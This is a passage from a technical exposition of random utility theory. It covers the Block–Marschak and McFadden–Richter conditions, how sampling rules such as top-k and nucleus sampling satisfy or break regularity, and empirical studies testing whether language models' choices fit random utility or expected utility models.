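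Block and Marschak found the version of this subtraction that works for any number of options. For an option a on a menu A, define

K(a, A) = Σ (−1)^|E∖A| · p(a, E), with the sum running over every menu E that contains all of A.

Here |E∖A| is the number of options in E that are not in A. In a random utility model, K(a, A) is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts everything outside A above a, and a above everything else in A. Probabilities can't be negative, so K(a, A) ≥ 0 for every a and A. These are the Block–Marschak inequalities. With three options they take three forms.

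| Inequality | What the left side is in a random utility model |
|---|---|
| p(a, {a, b, c}) ≥ 0 | Probability that a is on top |
| p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}) ≥ 0 | Probability of the ranking c, a, b |
| 1 − p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, c}) + p(a, {a, b, c}) ≥ 0 | Probability that a is last |

Swapping the letters gives nine more. The probability that a is last is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings with a at the bottom, so regularity already guarantees that it isn't negative.

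With four options, a choice rule can satisfy regularity and still break a Block–Marschak inequality. An example is top-k sampling, a common way of choosing a language model's next token, which keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores and applies the softmax rule to them. Suppose k = 2 and there are four tokens a, b, c and d, listed from highest score to lowest, with scores so close that whichever two are kept each get about half the probability.

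When only c and d are available, c gets half. If we add a, the code drops d, and c still gets half. The same happens if we add b instead. But if we add both a and b, the code drops c, whose share falls to zero. No token ever gains from an addition, so regularity holds. The Block–Marschak expression for c on the menu {c, d}, however, is

½ − ½ − ½ + 0 = −½.

No random utility model can do this. Adding *a* to the options *c* and *d* doesn't make *c* less likely to be chosen, so *a* never beats *c* on the occasions when *c* beats *d*. Neither does *b*, for the same reason. Therefore *c* should still win on all those occasions when *a* and *b* are both available, but top-k sampling never picks *c* then.

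The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that if a choice rule gives probabilities for every menu and satisfies all the Block–Marschak inequalities, some random utility model produces it. Samuel Fiorini published a shorter proof in 2004 that treats the inequalities as a problem about flow through a network. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) explain Fiorini's proof in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*.

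The points of Fiorini's network are sets of options. Each route starts at the empty set and adds one option at a time until it reaches the full set, so it ranks the options from worst to best. For example, the route that adds the bicycle, then the bus, then the train ranks the train highest and the bicycle lowest. The step that adds a to complete the set A carries a flow of K(a, A). Because the probabilities on each menu add up to one, the flow into each set equals the flow out of it, except at the empty set and the full set. If none of the flows is negative, we can always split the total into routes, and the amount on each route is the probability of that ranking.

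### When some menus are missing

To compute K(a, A), we need the probability of choosing a from every menu that contains A. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, and most experiments cover only a few of them, often only pairs.

Choices between pairs of options can still rule out a random utility model if the preferences form a loop. The diner from earlier always preferred onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Another diner might have each of these preferences only most of the time. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three, so in a random utility model their probabilities add up to at most 2. If the probabilities are equal, none can exceed two thirds. A diner who follows each preference 70% of the time therefore fits no random utility model, but one who follows each 60% of the time does fit one.

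On 80% of occasions, the 60% diner could draw one of the three rankings that agree with two of the preferences, such as onion, pineapple, mushroom. On the other 20%, he could draw the reverse of one of them, which agrees with only one preference. If the three rankings in each group are equally likely, each preference holds with probability 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. Every ranking he draws is transitive, but his majority choices form a cycle. In the same way, a random utility model could fit the four subjects in Ok and Tserenjigmid's data who violated weak transitivity.

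The opposite loop gives a lower limit, so the three probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes these conditions, called the triangle inequalities, as essentially the Block–Marschak conditions for pairs drawn from three options. According to *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2018), the triangle inequalities are also sufficient for random utility maximization to explain pairwise choices among up to five options.

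McFadden and Marcel Richter extended this counting argument to any collection of menus. A trial consists of a menu and some of the options on it, and it succeeds if the chooser picks one of those options. Their axiom of revealed stochastic preference covers every finite list of trials, with repeats allowed:

sum of the trials' success probabilities ≤ the largest number of trials that any single ranking passes.

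In the pizza example, the list has three trials, and the best ranking passes two of them. Every random utility model satisfies the axiom because its expected number of passed trials is an average over rankings, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

McFadden and Richter also proved the converse: any data that obey the axiom fit some random utility model. Stoye's one-paragraph proof treats the observed choice probabilities as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Each ranking is also a point, with coordinates that are all zeros and ones. The random utility models are the weighted averages of the ranking points, and they fill a solid with flat faces whose corners are those points.

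If the observed point lies outside the solid, a flat surface separates the two. The equation of this surface gives a weight to each choice, and the observed point has a higher weighted total than any ranking. We can adjust the surface slightly to make the weights fractions, then multiply them by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Adding a large enough constant to every weight removes any negative ones without changing the comparison, because the probabilities on each menu add up to one. If we then list each choice as a trial, repeated as many times as its weight, the list breaks the axiom.

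The axiom covers infinitely many lists. Stoye notes that a finite number of them would be enough, but finding those is usually too hard. Kono and colleagues show that if the data cover every menu, we only need lists in which no trial appears more than twice. They also show that more repeats can be necessary when some options' shares are always missing. For pairwise data, researchers have been looking since the 1980s for a set of conditions with no redundancies, but they have not found one that works for every number of options.

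Checking by computer whether a given data set fits a random utility model is also difficult. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) note in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows. There are more than 10^25 ways to rank 25 options. With earlier methods, a standard statistical test on a data set with 25 options took 57 hours. The paper's algorithm runs the same test in about 25 minutes on a single graphics card.

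A random utility model can also predict choices that nobody has recorded. Kono and colleagues used an experiment in which 141 people each chose six times from every subset of five lotteries. They hid how often people chose two of the lotteries and worked out which values a random utility model would allow. These ranges were much narrower than those they got by only requiring the probabilities to add up to one, especially on large menus. The test somewhat favored the theory, because the original data didn't quite fit any random utility model and Kono and colleagues instead computed the ranges from a softmax rule fitted to the data. Some of the real values fell slightly outside the ranges.

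### Different utilities, same choices

When a random utility model fits, we can learn which rankings the chooser draws and how often if there are three options and we have data from every menu, as the commuter's table shows, but we usually can't with four options. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that different distributions over preferences can generate identical choices, as Lin (2026) notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*.

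Suppose someone always prefers coffee and tea to milk and water. On half of all days she ranks coffee above tea, and on half she ranks milk above water. These could be the same days or opposite days. On any menu with coffee or tea, she picks one of those, so her ranking of milk and water doesn't matter. On the menu with only milk and water, her ranking of coffee and tea doesn't matter. Her choice probabilities are therefore the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether she ranks coffee above tea on the same days that she ranks milk above water.

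For every softmax rule with four or more options, many different distributions over rankings produce the same choice probabilities. The Gumbel model gives one such distribution, in which every ranking has a positive probability. With four drinks, for example, we can move equal small amounts of probability from "coffee, tea, milk, water" and "tea, coffee, water, milk" to "coffee, tea, water, milk" and "tea, coffee, milk, water" without changing any choice probability.

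Lin cites two ways to restore uniqueness. Christopher Turansick found the exact conditions under which choice data have only one explanation. Elchin Suleymanov showed that each random utility model has exactly one version in which, roughly, the order of the top options carries no information about the order of the ones below them.

Uniqueness also returns if the options are lotteries and every utility function in the distribution ranks them by expected utility, as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006. For example, suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100. We can set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $100 to 1, and let u be the chooser's utility for $50, which varies. If the choice is between $50 for certain and a chance t of winning $100, otherwise nothing, the chooser takes the $50 whenever u is greater than t. Repeating the offer with different values of t therefore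 reveals the whole distribution of u. With more prizes, choices between lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, which is enough to determine how the utilities vary together. Lin shows that uniqueness still holds if the chooser is also averse to disappointment, in the sense defined by Gul. Uniqueness fails for weighted expected utility, another well-known alternative to expected utility, once there are four or more prizes.

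The choice probabilities may not even show whether the choosers have rankings. Caliari and Petri imagine a town where half the diners prefer chicken to steak, the other half prefer steak to chicken, and everyone puts frogs' legs last. In a second town, half the diners behave like the man in Luce and Raiffa's story, and the other half do the reverse, ordering steak when the only alternative is chicken, and chicken when frogs' legs are also available. Chicken and steak get 50% each in both towns, with or without frogs' legs on the menu, so a random utility model fits the second town's choice probabilities perfectly even though nobody there follows a ranking.

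This example depends on an even split. If 51% of diners choose chicken and 49% choose steak on both menus, at least 2% must have a ranking. But Caliari and Petri prove that whenever a random utility model gives every option a positive probability, as softmax does, its choices could also come from a population in which some people follow no ranking. If we count each random number as a person, the segment sampler is such a population for softmax, because for some of those numbers its choices follow no ranking.

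### Which policies pass?

Suppose an operator removes some actions from a policy's menu and the scores of the remaining actions stay the same. Softmax sampling then satisfies IIA and is a random utility model. Always taking the highest-scoring action is also a random utility model, one that uses a single ranking.

An ε-greedy agent is also a random utility model, even though it violates IIA. Its greedy choices follow the ranking by score, and its random choices are equivalent to drawing a ranking uniformly at random and following it. Neither the score ranking nor the uniform draw depends on the menu, so together they form a single distribution over rankings.

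Thompson sampling draws a value for each action and takes the highest, so it is a form of random utility maximization as long as the agent's beliefs don't depend on the menu. In Pitis's example, the four equally likely draws give the rankings c a b, b c a, a c b and a b c. Learning complicates this because an agent that updates its beliefs between two choices draws from a different distribution each time. An agent that treats the menu as evidence, like the diner with the frogs' legs, can violate regularity.

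Short calculations, not taken from the literature, show that two other policies break regularity without any change in beliefs. One is a quantilizer, which ranks actions by utility and samples from the top fraction q of a given base distribution. It is meant to get good results while avoiding the extreme actions that a full maximizer might find. Suppose q is one half, the base distribution is uniform over the menu, and there are four actions, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. On the menu {a, b}, the top half is a alone, so the agent never takes b. On the full menu, the top half is a and b, so it takes b half the time. Adding two actions worse than b raises b's probability from 0 to ½. The same can happen for any q below 1 if there are enough actions, because adding enough worse actions can move an excluded action into the top fraction.

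Nucleus sampling, another common way to pick a language model's next token, has the same problem. It keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. For example, the threshold might be 0.5 and three tokens might have weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. When only the first two are available, the first reaches the threshold by itself, so the second is never chosen. When all three are available, the weights add up to 1.3, so the first token's probability is only 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The second token is then kept as well, and after rescaling, its probability rises from zero to 0.4.

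Quantilizers and nucleus sampling both set their cutoff relative to the whole menu, so adding poor options lets in better ones that had just missed it. Top-k sampling counts from the top, so adding poor options doesn't change which better ones it keeps. Caliari and Petri study the general case, in which a chooser makes a shortlist and then applies the softmax rule to it. If the weights can be anything, regularity is guaranteed only when the shortlist contains exactly the options that maximize some utility function. Top-k sampling doesn't meet this condition but still satisfies regularity, because the tokens it drops never have higher weights than the ones it keeps.

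In the table, "no" means that the property fails for at least some scores.

| Policy | Test case | Regularity | Random utility model | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Train-to-bus odds stay at 2.72 without the bicycle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ε-greedy (ε = 10%) | Bus-to-bicycle odds fall from 19 to 1 when the train is added | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thompson sampling, fixed beliefs | Odds of a against b fall from 3 to 2 when c is added | Yes | Yes | No |
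| Top-k sampling (k = 2) | c keeps its half if a or b is added, but gets nothing if both are | Yes | No | No |
| Nucleus sampling (threshold 0.5) | Second token rises from 0 to 0.4 when the third is added | No | No | No |
| Quantilizer (q = ½, uniform base) | b rises from 0 to ½ when c and d are added | No | No | No |

For language models, the order of the steps in the sampling code also matters. If the code removes tokens that an operator has banned before applying the nucleus cutoff, the violation above can occur. If it applies the cutoff to the whole vocabulary and then removes the banned tokens, the cutoff doesn't move, and the remaining tokens keep their ratios.

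The results in the table also assume that removing an option doesn't change the other scores. This holds when code deletes a token from the list of scores, but it may not hold when a language model picks from options described in its prompt, because the model recomputes all its scores whenever the prompt changes. Even plain softmax sampling doesn't guarantee regularity in that case. Chang and colleagues tested two language-model systems, and no random utility model fit the choices of either.

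## Do language models choose as a random utility model predicts?

Suppose we prompt a language model to choose between two investments, labeled A and B, by answering with one letter. If we sample from the model's unmodified probabilities, the softmax formula fits this choice exactly, because the answer is a single token. The formula would fit just as well if the model always favored the letter A, whatever the investments were. To find out whether the model has utilities for the investments, we have to include them in other prompts, with different labels and alternatives. The model computes new scores for each prompt, and nothing in its code guarantees that those scores will be consistent across prompts.

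Experimenters have tested three hypotheses about language models' choices. The strictest is that each option has the same systematic utility on every menu and that softmax turns these utilities into choice probabilities. A weaker hypothesis requires only that the random shocks to these utilities be independent and have the same distribution, which need not be Gumbel. The weakest allows any probability distribution over rankings of the options, as in the general definition of a random utility model. A language model can therefore violate the two stricter hypotheses and still fit some random utility model.

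### The same investments in different prompts

Buchanan and Foster tested the strictest hypothesis on twelve models that were available in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering. Each prompt offered investment portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and ended so that the next token had to be the label of the chosen portfolio. They set the temperature to 1 and turned off nucleus sampling, because it would have made the choice probabilities deviate from the softmax formula. They read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probabilities by repeating each query.

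A simple utility function describes the choices between pairs well:

V = μ − r(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and r measures risk aversion. The logarithm of the odds between two portfolios is β times the difference in V. For the seven open models, this formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the log odds. All twelve models are risk-averse, but their inverse temperatures vary widely. Consider a choice between a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The fitted values imply that Google's Gemma 4 takes the second portfolio more than 99.9% of the time, while the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models takes it only 53% of the time.

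All twelve models also give the higher probability to a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Their majority choices are mostly transitive. A model that favors a over b in one prompt and b over c in another nearly always favors a over c in a third.

Results on two other tests were much worse. The label invariance test offers the same portfolio twice, labeled A and B. Its score is twice the share of choices that go to the less favored label, so an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same letter scores 0. The IIA test adds a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others. If this changes the odds between the original two by a factor of f, the score is 2/(1 + f), where f is defined to be at least 1.

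| Model | Label invariance | IIA | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.857 |
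| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 |

Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1 on label invariance, which means they give one of the two letters more than 95% of the time. Gemma 4's IIA score of 0.122 means that the odds change by a factor of about 15, compared with a factor of 3 for a score of 0.5. Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest property, but in their table label invariance is lower for every model except Gemma 2.

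The good transitivity scores depend on a correction for label and position bias. The experimenters showed each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time, and took half the difference between the two log odds. This cancels any constant bonus for a label or position, so the scores describe the model without that bonus. When someone asks only once, the bonus still affects the answer. It does no harm if the two portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice if they are nearly equal.

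The IIA results refute the hypothesis that one softmax rule with fixed utilities describes choices on all these prompts, but not random utility in general, which allows a new option to change the odds between old ones, as the second bus did. The usual reason for such a change is that the new option resembles one of the old ones. That reason seems less relevant when the new option is a portfolio that is worse than both old ones and should rarely be chosen.

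Training can remove much of the label effect. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama model so that its log odds matched a chosen utility function, once with almost no risk aversion and once with more. Label invariance rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions. IIA rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the more risk-averse one. Training the model on a fixed utility therefore did not always make its odds more stable when the menu grew.

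### Thurstone models and incentives

Other researchers infer the utilities from the choices. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), fitted a Thurstone model to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes and reported that larger models choose more coherently. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. For example, they were higher for people of some nationalities than for others.

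In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds were lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth was policy proposals. A typical outcome is that 60 giant pandas are saved from dying. For each model and kind of outcome, they fitted utilities to some of the choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. Across the 28 fits, the predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, with a range of 88.9% to 100%.

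This accuracy is good evidence for a stable ranking of the outcomes, but weak evidence about the shocks. A prediction counts as correct if the model picks the outcome with the higher fitted utility, so assuming normal or Gumbel shocks would give almost the same accuracy. Many of the comparisons may have been easy, because always predicting the choice that saves more lives would get a lot of them right. Accuracy was lowest for the policies, which don't specify numbers of lives saved, though it still averaged 92.1%.

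Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models would work harder for outcomes with high fitted utility. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. In each pair of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three language-model judges, who saw only the task and the two texts, picked the better text from each of 8,400 pairs.

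The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger gap in utility didn't raise the win rate, and models wrote no better texts when the stated outcome was saving 1,000 human lives than when the competition had no stated outcome.

The models were able to write better. When the prompt stressed the importance of a good performance, the text won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised consequences also affected the writing, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of their comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. That may reflect training to avoid helping with harm, which could have this effect even if the model didn't believe that the sponsor exists.

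A random utility model predicts choices from menus, and the Thurstone model predicted those well. The experiment is evidence against the further assumption that the language model pursues the fitted utility in its other work. An agent that valued the outcome, believed the promise and could improve its essay with little effort would have written a better one. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, which might behave differently.

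### Strong stochastic transitivity

In the Thurstone fits, one ranking predicts most choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether the remaining choices look like independent noise around that ranking, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if someone chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, the probability that they choose a over c must be at least the larger of those two probabilities. For example, if the first two probabilities are 70% and 80%, the third must be at least 80%.

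Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy this condition. They use the term only for models whose shocks are independent and share one distribution, such as the softmax rule and Thurstone's Case V, and the statement is true for those models. In them, the probability of choosing a over b increases with v(a) − v(b). If a is chosen over b more often than not, and b over c, then v(a) − v(c) is at least as large as both v(a) − v(b) and v(b) − v(c). So a must be chosen over c at least as often as a is chosen over b, and at least as often as b is chosen over c.

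A general random utility model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, for example when the shocks have different spreads. Suppose the commuter's utilities for the train and the bus are normally distributed around 2 and 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while her utility for the bicycle is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 4, because it depends so much on the weather. She almost always takes the train over the bus, and she takes the bus over the bicycle 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to take the train over the bicycle almost always, but she does so only 69% of the time.

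For three options, random utility models in general only have to satisfy the triangle inequalities. If a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least 70% of the time, but a random utility model only requires at least 40%. Random utility models even allow the majority cycle of the 60% diner.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over triples of items, and compared the result with data simulated from a model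 with one score per item.

The choices fell short by more than the simulations did for every model and task, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. The smallest excesses may not mean much, because the simulation replaces an item's unknown score with its average win rate, which works best when the scores are close together. The larger ones are strong evidence against a single score per item with identical, independent shocks, but not against random utility in general.

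The explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer is a random utility model under the general definition. They suggest that a language model has several orderings and draws one each time it answers. In their statistical model, each ordering has its own scores, and the language model either flips a coin or applies the softmax rule to the scores it has drawn. The distribution of these draws is the same for every pair, so they amount to one distribution over rankings, much as in mixed logit. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. Correlated shocks might also explain the data, and the researchers note that their method can't distinguish the two explanations.

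The different orderings need not reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted orderings, which together have a weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the largest weight. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. This looks like confusion about a fact, but the statistical model treats it as a change of taste. When the researchers fitted the mixture to people's answers to the car dilemmas, they found three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. Those could belong to different people with stable views, whereas a single language model has to switch between its orderings.

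The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. For eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture is effectively a single ordering, as it is for Gemma 4 on the car dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes. A single ordering with this kind of noise always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet the test found excess violations in all eight cases.

Position effects could produce some of them. In the tests with a fixed order, the same item of each pair always comes first. Suppose two jokes have a score of 1.5, a third has a score of 0, and the joke listed first gets a bonus of 1. If the third joke always comes first, each of the better jokes beats it with log odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time. Between the two better jokes, the one listed first wins 73% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require that joke to beat the third at least 73% of the time,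 but it does so only 62% of the time, so the condition fails even though each joke has one fixed score.

Averaging over both orders removes this problem, because the average probability is again an increasing function of the difference in scores. The pooled data average over both orders, and the test still rejected a single score per item in nearly all cases. But the pooled data also mix four wordings, and if the scores differ between wordings, the experiment itself produces a mixture of orderings. So these two tests alone don't rule out presentation as the cause.

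### A test of every random utility model at once

Chang and colleagues tested the weakest hypothesis, that some distribution over rankings fits the choices. They asked two systems, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose from menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus consisted of all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each system answered 2,000 times per menu, or about 17.6 million times in total, and the watches appeared in a new random order each time.

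The test finds the random utility model whose choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones. The distance is the sum of the squared differences for each option on each menu, and it is zero if some random utility model fits perfectly. For the diner who followed each of his three circular pizza preferences 70% of the time, the closest random utility model has him follow each two thirds of the time. All six probabilities are off by 1/30, so the distance is 6 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.007.

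The reported distance was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.94 to 14.84) and 7.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.45 to 8.99). Both p-values were zero to three decimal places, so sampling noise does not plausibly explain these distances. No distribution over rankings of the 18 watches produces these choices, even if the shocks are correlated or not Gumbel.

The p-values don't measure the size of the violations. With 2,000 answers per menu, the standard error of each probability is at most 1.1 percentage points, so the test can detect small violations. The distance does measure size, but it adds up over thousands of menus, so it is mainly useful for comparing systems that faced the same menus. DeepSeek V4 Flash's distance from a random utility model was smaller than GPT-6 Luna's, and the difference is significant at the 10% level. Chang and colleagues' test did not reject random utility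 on data from a study of choice overload (p = 0.139), but those data covered only 301 menus, so the result doesn't show that the study's participants were more consistent than the two systems.

Showing the watches in random order isn't enough to guard against position effects on menus of three or more, as a short calculation (not taken from the literature) shows. Suppose three watches are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a system, which adds a bonus of 2 to whichever is listed first and picks the highest total. When only the two better watches are available, the system always picks the one listed first, so in random order each is chosen 50% of the time. If the worst watch is added and listed first, its total is only 2, so the system picks the best watch, with 3. The system also picks the best watch when it is listed first, and picks the second-best when that is first. The best watch's share therefore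 rises from one half to two thirds.

This breaks regularity, so no random utility model fits, even though the system has a fixed value for each watch and the experimenter randomized the order perfectly. Averaging over both orders cancels a position bonus in pairs, but in larger menus the bonus can still change how often the best option wins. Buchanan and Foster found strong label or position effects in most of their models, so a position bonus is a plausible cause of the failure with the watches, but the watch test can't show whether it is the cause.

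Reasoning before the answer could have a similar effect. Each possible reasoning text leads to its own softmax choice probabilities, and the observed probabilities are an average of these. This resembles mixed logit, except that in mixed logit the distribution of utilities is the same for every menu. If the menu includes a cheap watch, the model may start to reason about price, which could change the utilities of the other watches too. Its utilities would then depend on the menu, like those of the diner who learns something from the frogs' legs.

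### What counts as an option?

The system with the position bonus fails as a random utility model only if the options are watches. If "the best watch, listed first" and "the best watch, listed second" count as different options, worth 5 and 3, the same system always maximizes a single fixed utility, without any randomness. Denying that the options were the same is one of the defenses Davidson and Marschak considered.

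The defense makes the theory harder to refute. With 18 watches and up to 18 positions, there would be 324 options. Two prompts that list the same pair of watches in opposite orders would have no options in common, so regularity would not restrict how choices in one relate to choices in the other. If the wording of the prompt also counted as part of the option, menus worded differently would share no options, and any pattern of choices across wordings would fit some random utility model.

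If the options are defined as tokens, the softmax formula holds exactly for each prompt, but the menu is the whole vocabulary, so the model may choose something the experimenter did not offer. The larger Llama 3.1 model put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the portfolio labels.

The right definition of an option depends on what the choices are for. Someone who asks a system to buy a watch cares which watch arrives, not its position in a list, so for that person the options are the 18 watches. No random utility model fits how either GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash chose among them.

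## Is a random utility maximizer an expected utility maximizer?

A policy can fit a random utility model perfectly and still not be an expected utility maximizer. An expected utility maximizer has one fixed utility function over outcomes, whereas a random utility model draws a new function for every choice. The best argument that softmax policies are still expected utility maximizers treats the randomness as part of the world instead of the utility function.

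### Shocks as states of the world

Suppose a man looks out of the window before he leaves for work, and takes an umbrella on some days but not others. He has a single utility function over pairs of an action and a state of the world, such as "umbrella, rain", but his tastes seem to fluctuate to someone who never sees the weather.

The commuter's shocks can play the part of the weather. Let the state s be the full list of one morning's shocks, and let

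u(a, s) = v(a) + ε(a, s),

where ε(a, s) is the shock to option a in state s. This function never changes. A plan assigns an option to every state, and its expected utility is the average of u over the states. Taking the option with the highest total in each state maximizes every term of that average, so no plan does better. On this description the commuter is an expected utility maximizer who sees the state before she chooses. The softmax probabilities are the frequencies of the states in which each option is best.

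The argument is valid, but it changes what counts as an outcome. Taking the bus with a shock of 1.2 and taking it with a shock of −0.3 must be different outcomes, 1.5 apart in utility, even if the journeys are otherwise identical. For a commuter the difference may be real, because on some mornings she is in the mood to read on the bus. It is harder to accept for a language model whose sampling code adds Gumbel noise to the logits, because the noise only affects which token is chosen. If two different shocks lead to the same token, the user sees no difference, so a utility function over tokens or their effects assigns both cases the same utility.

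When outcomes are described this finely, any rule that picks an option in each state maximizes expected utility on a single menu, because we can set u to 1 for the option it picks in that state and 0 for the rest. The usual axioms also require the agent to rank lotteries over any combination of outcomes. If the shock is part of the outcome, some of these lotteries would have to deliver "bus with a shock of 1.2" on a morning when the bus's shock is −0.3, so nobody could offer them.

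### A coin flip before the trip

We can instead leave the shocks out of the outcomes and check whether a softmax policy's choices between lotteries meet the conditions of expected utility theory. Suppose a delivery robot correctly computes the expected utilities of two routes, then chooses between them using the softmax rule with β = 1. If one route's expected utility is 1 higher, an expected utility maximizer would always take that route, but the robot takes it only 73.1% of the time. The robot takes the worse route the other 26.9% of the time, even if the outcome of each route is certain.

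Suppose the robot has to book a route before a fair coin flip decides whether the trip goes ahead. On heads it travels by the route it booked, and on tails it stays in the depot. The two bookings differ in expected utility by ½, so the robot books the better route 62.2% of the time. Under independence, its choice probabilities should not change, because the booking matters only on heads, and then the routes are the same as before. If the robot chose after the coin landed heads, it would take the better route 73.1% of the time. Its choice therefore depends on whether it decides before or after the flip, although the flip carries no information about the routes. If the trip had only a 10% chance of going ahead, the robot would book the better route 52.5% of the time.

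The coin flip halves the expected utilities, but each booking is a new option with a shock of the usual size. The percentage falls because the shocks are now larger relative to the expected utilities.

This robot has already computed the expected utilities, so it saves no effort by ignoring them more often when less is at stake. In that respect it differs from a person, who may well have good reason to take less care when the stakes are low, because being careful takes effort.

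Another test is to let the robot choose a coin flip between the two routes. If the routes are equally good, all three options have the same expected utility, so the robot chooses the coin flip a third of the time. It loses no expected utility by doing so, but an agent that strictly prefers one route ranks the coin flip between the two and never puts it first. As in the red bus and blue bus problem, adding similar options makes this worse. With nine different lotteries between the two routes, such as a 10% chance of the first and a 90% chance of the second, the robot would choose one of the lotteries 82% of the time.

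None of this affects the robot's majority choices. Between any two lotteries, it picks the one with the higher expected utility more than half the time, whether 73.1% or 52.5%. If we define its preferences by what it chooses most often from each pair, they are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy independence. The robot therefore has an expected utility ranking, although it often chooses the lower-ranked lottery.

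### Random expected utility

In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* (2006), the chooser instead draws a utility function over outcomes at random and ranks lotteries by their expected utility under that function. A shock to an outcome's utility then affects each lottery in proportion to the outcome's probability, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in their shocks and in their utilities by the same factor.

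In the earlier example with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, suppose the utility of $50 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser then takes $50 over a 40% chance of $100 whenever that utility is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time. If a coin flip first decides whether there will be any prize, she compares a 50% chance of $50 with a 20% chance of $100. She still takes the first whenever the utility of $50 is above 0.4, so the probability stays at 60%. If she can also flip a coin between the two original offers, she does so only in a tie, which has probability zero.

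Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a choice rule for lotteries has this form if and only if it satisfies four axioms.

| Axiom | Meaning | Softmax over expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Adding lotteries to a menu never raises the probability of one already there | Holds |
| Linear | Mixing every lottery on a menu with the same other lottery, in the same proportion, changes no probability | Fails (73.1% falls to 62.2%) |
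| Extreme | A lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu has probability 0 | Fails (a third instead of 0) |
| Mixture continuous | Probabilities don't jump as we gradually change the proportions in which we mix two menus | Fails when two lotteries merge |

The last failure is easy to miss because the softmax formula is continuous. Suppose the menu contains four options: the two equally good routes, a lottery with a 49% chance of the first route, and a lottery with a 51% chance of it. Softmax chooses each option with probability 25%, so it chooses one of the two lotteries 50% of the time. If we move both lotteries to exactly 50%, they become the same lottery. The menu then has three options, and softmax chooses the even lottery only 33% of the time.

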